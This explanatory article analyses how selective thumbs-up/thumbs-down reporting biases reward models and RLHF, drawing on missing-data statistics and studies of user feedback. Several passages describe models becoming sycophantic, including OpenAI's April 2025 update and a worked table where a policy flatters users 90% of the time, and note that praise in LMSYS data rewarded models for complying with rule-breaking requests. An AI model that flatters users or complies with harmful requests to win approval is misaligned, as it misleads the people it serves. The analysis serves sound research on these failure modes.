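# Learning alignment from unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when users choose what to rate

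## What thumbs ratings record and what they leave out

Unpaired binary feedback is a yes-or-no rating of a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt to compare it with. Users of AI assistants give it by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, though most of the time they press neither. Companies use these ratings to estimate how well an assistant is doing and to train its next version. Both uses are harder because users choose which answers to rate, and a dissatisfied user may be more likely to rate an answer than a satisfied one.

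### How a language model learns from human judgements

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. The model then writes fluently, but it has had no training on which of two fluent answers people prefer. For most requests, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect human judgements. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgements to train the model in two steps.

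The first step produces a reward model, a model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y), high for answers that people would like. In the second step developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, written π, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over answers. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write the goal as

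maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the language model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers want the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from π_ref will produce odd answers that score well but that nobody likes. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the judgements, but flaws in the data affect them just as much.

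### One answer or two

Most RLHF data consists of comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the choice depend on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The subtraction matters more than it looks. Suppose the prompt asks for something the model does badly, so that every answer disappoints, or suppose the person judging is hard to please. Either circumstance lowers both rewards by about the same amount and drops out of the difference.

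A single thumbs rating reflects the difficulty of the request and the user's temper as well as the quality of the answer. In one experiment in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers scored single answers from 1 to 5, and a reward model with access to the text and to the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores. Individual workers tended to score high or low, and they rarely changed their score within a session. Users who give thumbs ratings very likely differ in leniency too, but the 5% figure does not carry over to thumbs because it comes from recruited workers using a five-point scale.

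Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues describe an assistant that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up will come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down mostly from coding requests. A reward model can fit these ratings quite well by learning to tell code from prose, but that doesn't help improve the assistant's code.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer chosen in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. With a thumbs rating, the user at least judges the answer on its own. Thumbs ratings are also cheap to collect, and they come from the people the assistant is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Meta, built a training method on user reactions partly because expert annotators who follow written guidelines may not share everyday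 users' priorities. They also caution that user feedback is often binary and sparse, and occasionally adversarial.

### Approval, silence and the log

As above, x is the prompt and y the answer. Let A = 1 if the user who received the answer approves of it and A = 0 if not, whether or not they say so. Let R = 1 if that user leaves a rating and R = 0 if they don't. F is the sign of the rating, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and it exists only when R = 1. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the same three variables under slightly different letters. Both that paper and the analysis here assume that users who rate press the button they mean, so F = A whenever R = 1. Misclicks and coordinated voting break that assumption.

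A and R sort answers into four groups by whether the user approves of the answer and whether the user rates it. In an example with 1,000 answers, users approve of 625 and disapprove of 375. They rate 3.2% of the answers they approve of and 8% of those they disapprove of.

| | User rates | User stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves | 20 (thumbs-up) | 605 (hidden) | 625 (hidden) |
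| User disapproves | 30 (thumbs-down) | 345 (hidden) | 375 (hidden) |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The log contains 20 thumbs-up, 30 thumbs-down and 950 unrated answers, but it doesn't show which of the unrated answers users approved of. Dividing the thumbs-up by all the ratings gives 20/50, or 40% approval, when the true rate is 62.5%. Counting silence as disapproval is much less accurate. It gives 2% approval, although users approved of about 64% of the answers they didn't rate.

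Collecting more of the same data does not correct the estimate. With a million answers and the same rating habits, the log would contain 20,000 thumbs-up and 30,000 thumbs-down, and the estimate would be a very precise 40%. A quantity is identified if unlimited observable data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, illustrate a failure of identification with an automated judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human labels for comparison, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

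The rates behind the table will come up often enough to need symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | approval probability: the chance that the user who received an answer approves of it | 0.625 |
| s₊ | reporting rate of users who approve | 0.032 |
| s₋ | reporting rate of users who disapprove | 0.08 |
| κ | reporting ratio, s₋ / s₊ | 2.5 |
| u | thumbs-up share of all answers, q · s₊ | 0.02 |
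| d | thumbs-down share of all answers, (1 − q) · s₋ | 0.03 |

Here q is an average over all answers, but it can also stand for the chance of approval for one particular answer to one particular prompt, which a reward model would ideally learn. The distortion is easiest to see in odds. The true odds of approval are 625 to 375, or 5 to 3. Dividing them by the reporting ratio of 2.5 gives 2 to 3, which matches the log's 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down ratings.

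The figures are invented but plausible. Morandi and Viswanathan ran their simulations on data with a true approval rate of 62.5%, and they guess that the reporting ratio for real feedback buttons is around 2.5. They estimate that 0.5% to 5% of answers in production get any rating, so the example is at the high end. The error can also be much larger than 22.5 points. When they let the reporting ratio range up to 10 across topics, the plain average of the ratings was 26%. They also cite a production system where the ratings implied 34% and the true figure was reported as 83%, but the 83% comes from a correction method that Morandi helped to devise, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

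Some products record only a positive action, such as copying an answer, so their logs contain even less information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, divide users into the same four groups, but here only those who approve and act are recorded. A user who doesn't copy an answer because they dislike it looks the same in the log as one who loves it and moves on. Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where people copy good answers into their notes, with open-ended chat, where people rarely copy anything even when they enjoy it. The absence of a copy is therefore mild evidence of disappointment after a factual answer, but almost no evidence of anything in a chat.

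### Three ways for a rating to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Rubin introduced this scheme in 1976, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it using a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading. The scheme applies directly to thumbs ratings, where the missing value is A, the user's opinion.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of going missing. Suppose an assistant asked for ratings on 5% of its answers, chosen at random, and every user it asked replied. Apart from sampling noise, the average of those ratings would match the average if all answers had been rated.

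The misleadingly named missing at random (MAR) assumption allows the chance that an answer is rated to differ between groups that the data record, provided it is the same for every answer within a group. If 500 of the 1,000 answers are about writing and 500 about code, and users approve of 80% of the writing answers and 45% of the coding answers, they again approve of 625 in total. If they rate 2% of writing answers and 8% of coding answers, whether or not they approve of them, writing gets 10 ratings, 8 of them positive, and coding gets 40, 18 of them positive. The plain average is 26/50, or 52%, because coding answers are over-represented among the ratings. But the log records the topic, so an analyst can calculate the approval rate within each topic and weight the two equally, because each topic makes up half the answers. The result is 62.5%.

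Ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a rating is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for all recorded data. If displeased users are 2.5 times likelier to rate within both writing and coding, the ratings are biased within each topic, and reweighting topics cannot correct them. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulated data, where users' opinions affected whether they rated, correcting for topic alone moved the estimate from 26% to 36%, still well short of 62.5%. Unrecorded causes can create the same problem. For example, a user on a deadline may be quicker both to dislike an answer and to complain about it, but the log doesn't record deadlines.

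MNAR is the realistic case for ratings that people volunteer. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed users of an online radio service who could rate the songs they heard, and 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. People don't always describe their own habits accurately, and rating songs may differ from rating chatbot answers. Still, opinion probably matters at least as much when a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question the user cares about. "Selective reporting" is a broad term for any rating behaviour in which the chance of a rating depends on the answer, the topic, the user or the user's opinion, so it covers both the topic example and MNAR.

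### Terms from positive-unlabeled learning

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, in which a classifier is trained from known positives and from unlabeled cases that mix positives and negatives. A log of only copies or only thumbs-up contains this kind of data. Bekker and Davis (2020) survey the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, and three of the field's terms recur below.

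The class prior is the share of all answers, rated or not, that users approve of, which is 62.5% in the example. Propensity is the probability that an answer receives a rating. PU researchers use the word more narrowly, for the probability that a positive case gets its label, which is 3.2% for thumbs-up in the example. The "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption is that every approved answer has the same chance of getting a thumbs-up. Many PU methods depend on this assumption, under which the 20 thumbs-up are a random sample of the 625 approved answers.

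People have confused SCAR with MCAR because the names sound alike. Bekker and Davis note that missing labels in PU data always depend on the class, because negatives are never labeled. The running example can satisfy SCAR, with every approved answer having the same 3.2% chance of being labeled, while opinions in the log as a whole are missing not at random. SCAR fails if users copy good factual answers but never copy good conversation, because the copies are then a sample of good factual answers only.

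### Approval and intended behaviour

In the example, 40% of the ratings are thumbs-up, but 62.5% of all users approve of their answers. If all 1,000 users rated honestly, the log would contain 625 thumbs-up and 375 thumbs-down, which would match what users approve of. But what users approve of can differ from what the model ought to do. Some of the thumbs-up could be for confident but wrong medical advice that the user could not check, or for praise of a bad business plan, and some of the thumbs-down could be for accurate answers that the user did not want to hear.

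Lambert lists sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, among the biases that enter preference data through human judgement itself. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025 after an update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, one of several changes that may have contributed. The company conceded that the model had "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

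Thumbs ratings can produce a flattering model in two ways. The users who enjoy flattery may be a minority who press thumbs-up more often than other users, in which case better data on the users who don't rate would expose the problem. But if most users enjoy flattery, the training signal would favour it just as strongly even after a perfect correction for who rates. Detecting this second problem requires a standard other than approval, such as an expert checking whether the answer was true.

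## Measuring who rates, and which answers they rate

A team that saves only the rated answers can't calculate what fraction of answers users rate. In the running example, it would have 50 ratings and no record of whether users saw 1,000 answers or 100,000. The first step is therefore to log every answer the assistant shows, along with the prompt, the time it was shown, a pseudonymous user ID, the position in the conversation, the app or device, the model version and whether the thumbs buttons were visible. The time of the rating belongs in the log too, because some users rate an answer long after reading it.

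### What rating tables can show

With a full log, the team can compute the share of answers in any group that got a thumbs-up, u, and the share that got a thumbs-down, d. Suppose the earlier example has 10,000 answers, again split evenly between writing and coding, and users still like 80% of the writing answers and 45% of the coding answers. In both topics, users now rate 3.2% of the answers they like and 8% of those they dislike.

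| Topic | Answers shown | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5,000 | 128 | 80 | 4.2% |
| Code | 5,000 | 72 | 220 | 5.8% |

Coding answers get nearly three times as many thumbs-down as writing answers, here because they are worse. But the counts would be the same if users approved of 62.5% of the answers in both topics and programmers were quicker to complain. Programmers would then rate 11.7% of the answers they disliked and 2.3% of those they liked, while people with writing requests would rate about 4% of both. We can't determine which explanation is correct by splitting the log more finely.

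The tables are still worth making, because they show where the ratings come from.

| Breakdown | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Which requests dominate the ratings | Whether a topic has worse answers or fussier users |
| User | Whether a few people supply most of the ratings | What people who never rate think |
| Position in the conversation | Whether ratings cluster late, or after repeated attempts | What people who left early thought |
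| Interface | Whether a redesign changed rating habits | Which design gives ratings closer to real opinion |
| Model version | Whether ratings changed at a release | Whether approval changed, or only the urge to rate |

Comparing ratings across interface designs can be the most informative breakdown if the team shows each design to a random group of users and keeps the model fixed. Approval should then be about the same in every group, so any difference in ratings comes from how users report it. Some designs treat the two buttons differently. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, reports that by May 2024 a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaint categories. An extra step after only one button could change how readily people press it.

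Comparing model versions supports a weaker inference. If u and d both rise after a release, at least one reporting rate must have risen, because approval and disapproval can't both become more common.

The timing of a rating request matters most when the request comes at the end of a task. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied assistants that guide people through recipes and DIY jobs. Users who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, while those who never started one gave 3.05. An app that asked for ratings only on completion would get none from the users who never started.

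### Volunteered and assigned song ratings

The clearest evidence on which items people choose to rate comes from music. In August and September 2006, Marlin and colleagues recruited listeners through a link in the player of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. Each listener rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each song as a reminder. The researchers then looked up the ratings the same people had already volunteered for songs on that list. Among the 5,400 listeners with at least ten such ratings, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the assigned songs than for the volunteered ones.

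The gap came mainly from which songs people had rated, not from people rating more harshly in a survey. About 1,700 survey ratings covered a song that the same listener had also rated in normal use, and the two scores mostly agreed. Some of the gap arose because listeners could steer their station towards music they liked, so they rarely heard songs they hated. The rest probably came from listeners choosing which of the songs they heard to rate. In the accompanying survey, 94% of listeners said they "very often" rate a song they love, 78% a song they hate, and only 37% a song they feel neutral about.

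Online products tend to get many five-star reviews, a smaller number of one-star reviews and few in between. People with lukewarm opinions often don't write reviews, and buyers mostly choose products they expect to like. We can't tell from the reviews alone how much each of these contributes to this pattern.

Chatbot users may often leave an answer unrated because they are indifferent to it, so thumbs ratings probably over-represent strong opinions, both positive and negative. Which of the two is more over-represented depends on the product. LaunchCast listeners were somewhat more likely to rate songs they loved than songs they hated, which would put the reporting ratio κ below 1, compared with 2.5 in the running example. A likely reason is that praising a song improved what the station played next, whereas chatbot users usually get nothing for giving a thumbs-up.

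The experiment also left out people who didn't choose to take part. Marlin and colleagues chose the songs at random, but the listeners volunteered by clicking on the link. Any copy of the experiment would have the same gap, because assigning items at random only shows what participants think of items they would normally skip.

### How often users press the buttons

Few operators publish a rating rate together with the counts behind it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) is one good source. It uses nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own developers, and samples 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. These developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and the ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Readers therefore need to know whether a rating rate counts turns or conversations before they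 can interpret it.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a higher voting rate for a web tool that writes review comments on research papers. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, or 2.5%. They liked 407 and disliked 283, so 59% of the votes were likes. If displeased users were 2.5 times as likely to vote as pleased users, the true approval rate would be 78%. If pleased users were more likely to vote, as with LaunchCast, it would be below 59%. Both products' voting rates fall within the 0.5% to 5% range that Morandi and Viswanathan estimated, although neither product is a general-purpose chatbot.

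Users of the same tool marked 24% of the comments they liked as resolved, and 41% of those they disliked, probably because many people used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A team that took "resolved" to mean the comment had helped could easily misread these clicks.

*Constraining Participation* surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 76% said they had given thumbs feedback. About half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers had sought out people who leave feedback, and they caution that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often users in general rate answers. The survey is more useful for learning why some people don't rate. Among the 78 respondents who had never left feedback through the interface, about a third said they hadn't known they could, a reason unrelated to the quality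 of the answers.

### Feedback in the next message

Users who ignore the buttons often react in their next message, by thanking the assistant, correcting it or asking again in different words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorted these reactions into one positive category and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, and asking for clarification. Its conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection in which many users were trying out and comparing models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same categories to that collection and to WildChat, where people used ChatGPT models free in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label all of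 WildChat's multi-turn conversations for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of developers' messages.

| Source | Data and labels | How often feedback appeared | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | LMSYS, by hand | 77 of 223 conversations | 92 to 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat, by hand | 30 of 34 second messages | mostly negative |
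| Shi and colleagues | WildChat, by GPT-4 | 12.8% of 148,715 conversations | 3.4 to 1 |
| Nam and colleagues | Cider Chat, by model | 8% of turns | 7 to 1 |

The two WildChat rows differ widely. The hand-labelled sample is tiny, but differences in how feedback was defined and detected probably explain more of the gap. One scheme counts a request for clarification as feedback, while another treats it as the next question. Automatic labelling also misses a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested their improved prompt on conversations they had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the feedback. A team that wants to track written feedback over time should therefore keep the detector fixed and check a sample by hand.

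In all four sources, complaints far outnumber praise. If users approved of 62.5% of answers, as in the running example, Nam's 7 to 1 ratio of complaints to praise would mean that a displeased user is nearly 12 times as likely to comment as a pleased one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users complain more because a correction helps them get a better answer, while thanks don't.

People who record their reactions on request express much more satisfaction than the users in the table. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) asked participants to note privately what satisfied or dissatisfied them in each response. Explicit affirmation made up between 69% and 76% of the reactions in every topic. The participants differed from the users in the table and knew that researchers would evaluate their notes, so the two sets of numbers can't be used to calculate a reporting ratio. They are consistent with the idea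 that many silent users are content.

Written feedback may share the biases of thumbs ratings, so it isn't an independent check on them. Shi and colleagues adapted their criteria from a system that used GPT-4 to identify signs of satisfaction in conversations with thumbs ratings. If people who never press the buttons express displeasure differently, those criteria could miss it. The two signals also rarely occur together. In the Google logs, only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative message, though the two tended to agree in those turns.

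Some users also form their opinions too late for either signal to capture them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, found users who sent a personal message that Claude had drafted and later wrote that they regretted sending it. Others may have regretted it too but never returned to say so. If a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, that rating would still count as approval.

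### Which prompts attract praise

In each collection, Liu and colleagues also compared 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written of the three groups, perhaps because users appreciate a good answer to a hard and specific request. In LMSYS they were the worst written, and many of the users who wrote them were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it complied. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections.

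An assistant trained to repeat the praised answers from LMSYS would learn, in part, to comply with harmful requests. The team could have found this through a breakdown by topic that included a category for such requests. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, because models refused in fewer than 3% of the sampled turns.

### Whether written feedback improved the models

The evidence from training is mixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 positive examples, and a human judge preferred each fine-tuned model to its original in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals were base models with no training in conversation, so almost any decent chat data would have helped them.

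In a harder test, Liu and colleagues first applied KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without needing paired answers. After training on LMSYS feedback, the chat model Vicuna-7B didn't improve on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Mistral-7B started with much lower scores and improved on both benchmarks after training on WildChat feedback.

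They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers and trained on those. On WildBench, training on new answers to random prompts did slightly or clearly better in all four comparisons than training on new answers to prompts that drew complaints. The opposite would be expected if complaints point to a model's weaknesses. Letting GPT-4o-mini read the complaint before rewriting raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. WildBench scores may have fallen because its requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely.

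Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that automated judges hide the benefit of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, such as a missing condition in a database command, and asked models to revise the answers. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without it, and a larger one fixed 96% and 86%. When only the larger model's revision with feedback had fixed the error, an automated judge preferred that revision just 55% of the time. On complaints from real conversations, that figure fell to 34%.

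This is a serious problem for evaluations like that of Liu and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to score their models. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, though. The experiments counted a revision as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The automated judgements also agreed poorly with human ones, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Finally, the experiments tested revisions of single answers, so they don't show whether training on the feedback would help.

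In the same paper, a language model screened the real complaints and classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. In one of the other complaints, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The written complaint makes clear that this is a personal requirement, but a thumbs-down would look the same as one for a recipe that doesn't work.

### A few people can supply most of the ratings

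Which users rate is a separate question from which answers get rated. The running example's overall rating rate of 5% could mean that everyone rates one answer in 20, or that one user in ten rates half of their answers and the rest never rate. In the second case, the ratings reflect only a tenth of the users, however many ratings are collected. A table of ratings per user shows which case applies.

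Users can differ greatly in how many items they rate. In a Yahoo dataset of 15,400 listeners and 1,000 songs, the lightest raters had rated 1% of the songs and the heaviest 65%, according to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018). It is unclear how much of this gap comes from listeners' choices about what to rate, because a song without a rating may never have played for that listener. For a chatbot, a log of every answer shown removes that ambiguity.

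Heavy raters can change a result on their own. If one annoyed user gave 15 of the 30 thumbs-down in the running example, leaving that person out would raise the share of positive ratings from 40% to 57%. Any headline number is worth recomputing with a cap on ratings per user, and it helps to treat all of one person's ratings as a single cluster when calculating the margin of error. Giving each rater equal weight is also reasonable, but it measures the average rater's opinion rather than the average rating. Neither average includes people who never rate. In the ChatGPT survey, daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs, so the people who never rate probably include many occasional users.

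### Careless raters and the attentiveness model

It would help to identify users who rate without much thought, but comparing their ratings with an outsider's judgement is not a reliable way to do so. In the study of recipe and DIY assistants, three annotators read each transcript and guessed how satisfied the user had been. Their scores correlated at 0.70 with each other but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. The users may have been careless, or may have known something that wasn't in the transcript, such as how the dish turned out.

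Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, infer carelessness from a user's choices alone. Their method needs comparisons: each user repeatedly sees two answers, one from a stronger model A and one from a weaker model B, and picks one. Let μ be the chance that a careful reader prefers A, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. Then

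P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A in about 40 of 50 comparisons, while a user with attentiveness η = 0.2 picks it in about 28. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users. The team then trains only on choices by users who seem attentive.

The equation can't separate a user's attentiveness from μ, however many choices that user makes. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or nearly random with μ = 1. Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of labelled comparisons.

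They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the untrained one by 1 to 6 percentage points across four settings. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, since careful and careless users then pick A equally often. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the equation assumes. A real user who likes short answers might often prefer the weaker model's answers, and the filter would discard those careful choices as noise.

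Moving the method to thumbs ratings would be difficult. Someone who picks between two shuffled answers without reading them will choose each model about half the time, which gives the equation its baseline. A careless thumbs user might press thumbs-up every time, or whichever button is closer. Thumbs ratings also provide far less data per person. The Google developers averaged about half a rating each in nine weeks, while the simulation used 50 choices per user.

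## What the ratings can and cannot identify

How much a team can learn about approval from thumbs ratings depends on what it logged and on how reporting rates vary from answer to answer. The results below assume that data is unlimited and, as before, that users who rate press the button they mean, so any remaining error comes from who chooses to rate.

### How selective reporting shifts the log-odds

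Suppose many users receive the same answer y to the same prompt x. Dividing the thumbs-up share, q · s₊, by the thumbs-down share, (1 − q) · s₋, gives the odds that a rating is a thumbs-up:

(q · s₊) / ((1 − q) · s₋) = (q / (1 − q)) / κ

because κ = s₋ / s₊. Taking logarithms turns the division by κ into a subtraction:

log-odds among rated answers = true log-odds of approval − log κ

In the running example, the true log-odds are log(5/3) = 0.51 and log κ is log(2.5) = 0.92. The difference is −0.41, which is the log-odds of 40%. A reward model trained to predict the sign of each rating learns the left-hand side of this equation, because its score is a log-odds that the logistic function converts to a probability. The shift depends only on the ratio of the reporting rates, so it would be the same if both rates were ten times higher.

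Epidemiologists have long used a version of this result. Jiang and Ding (2016) prove in *The Directions of Selection Bias* that the odds ratio between two groups among people who enter a study equals the true odds ratio multiplied by a term for how group and outcome jointly affect entry. For two answers with reporting ratios κ₁ and κ₂, that term is κ₂/κ₁. The odds ratio computed from the ratings is therefore correct whenever κ₁ = κ₂, even if users rate one answer far more often than the other.

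### When the reporting ratio is constant

If κ is 2.5 for every prompt and every answer, all the log-odds fall by 0.92 and nothing else changes. The same thing happens in medical case-control studies, where researchers recruit most of the people who have a rare disease and only a small fraction of those who don't. Prentice and Pyke showed in 1979 that logistic regression on such data still consistently estimates the slopes, which measure how much each factor raises or lowers the log-odds. A single study cannot recover the intercept, according to *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021). It also cannot recover differences or ratios of risks, only odds ratios. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) adds that logistic regression recovers the odds ratios only if the model has the correct functional form.

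A reward model trained under a constant κ can rank answers correctly, even across prompts, but its probabilities are wrong. True odds of 2.5 to 1 in favor of approval appear as even odds in the ratings, so a team that keeps only answers with a predicted thumbs-up chance above 50% is keeping only those that more than 71% of users approve of.

The error also matters if the team uses the predicted probability as the reward. Two answers with true approval of 90% and 80% would appear to have 78% and 62%. The order is still right, but the gap grows from 10 points to about 17, so training would favour the better answer more strongly than it should. Using the log-odds as the reward avoids this, because the error subtracts the same constant from every answer's log-odds, which leaves the gaps unchanged.

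### When it depends on the prompt

People asking for code may complain more readily than people asking for poems. If κ varies by prompt but is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the scores of all answers to that prompt fall by the same amount, log κ(x). This doesn't change how those answers rank against each other, but it makes comparisons between a coding answer and a poem unreliable.

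A policy trained on these log-odds is also unaffected. For the KL-penalised training goal given earlier, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − log κ(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(−log κ(x) / β). That factor is the same for every answer, so it also multiplies Z(x) and cancels. The paper states more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

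For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, users approve of the first 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and β is 1. The policy then weights each answer by its odds of approval, which are 4 and 1, and gives the first answer 80% of the time. If κ is 2.5 for this prompt, the odds in the ratings are 1.6 and 0.4, and if κ is 6, they are 0.67 and 0.17. The ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, so the policy still gives the first answer 80% of the time.

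*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless if they all give the same result in the intended application. Errors that depend only on the prompt are therefore harmless when training a policy with a KL penalty, but not when choosing which topics most need improvement, because a topic with a high κ looks worse than it is.

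A reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels exactly only at the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* says that leaving this term in the reward can make training updates very noisy, which is one reason developers usually subtract a baseline for each prompt.

A more serious problem is that most prompts in a real log appear once, with a single answer, so the reward model has to infer from other prompts how much of a low score is due to the prompt. If coding prompts have a high κ, the model could learn to give lower scores to answers that contain code. The policy would then avoid code when a user asks a question that either code or prose could answer, even though κ does not depend on the answer.

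### When it depends on the answer

Users may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear and a thumbs-up to a flattering one, or they may leave either unrated. The table below compares two such answers to the same prompt, using invented reporting rates. The last two rows show how often a policy would give each answer, assuming β = 1 and a reference model that gives both equally often.

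| | Correct but unwelcome | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| True approval, q | 70% | 60% |
| s₊ | 1% | 5% |
| s₋ | 8% | 3% |
| κ | 8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 answers | 7 | 30 |
| Thumbs-down per 1,000 answers | 24 | 12 |
| Thumbs-up among ratings | 23% | 71% |
| Policy trained on true log-odds | 61% | 39% |
| Policy trained on ratings | 10% | 90% |

More users approve of the correct answer, but the flattering one gets much better ratings. A policy trained on these ratings flatters users 90% of the time. With a smaller β it does so even more often, and at β = 0.5 it gives the correct answer about 1% of the time.

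The order can reverse with much smaller differences in reporting. The true odds of approval are 2.33 for the correct answer and 1.5 for the flattering one, a ratio of 1.56, so the ratings reverse the order whenever the correct answer's κ is more than 1.56 times the flattering answer's. If the flattering answer had a κ of 2.5, a κ of 3.9 for the correct answer would reverse the order.

The reporting ratio can vary by answer even if no individual user's opinion affects whether they rate. Suppose half of users are heavy raters, who rate 10% of the answers they get, and the other half are light raters, who rate 1%, regardless of opinion. Answer A pleases 90% of the heavy raters and 40% of the light raters, while answer B pleases 40% of the heavy raters and 90% of the light raters. Both answers have 65% approval overall, but A gets 85% thumbs-up among its ratings and B gets 45%, because heavy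 raters supply ten of every eleven ratings. Averaged over all users, κ is about 0.3 for A and 2.3 for B. In this case, the team could correct the error by calculating approval separately for heavy and light raters, as long as the light raters supply enough ratings.

Rough knowledge of reporting habits is sometimes enough to tell the direction of the error. Jiang and Ding consider two factors that each make selection more likely and don't reinforce each other. Among the selected cases, the odds ratio between these factors is no higher than the true one. In their example, a study found an odds ratio of 1.42 between antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death. If each made a family more likely to enter the study, without reinforcing the other, the true ratio was at least 1.42.

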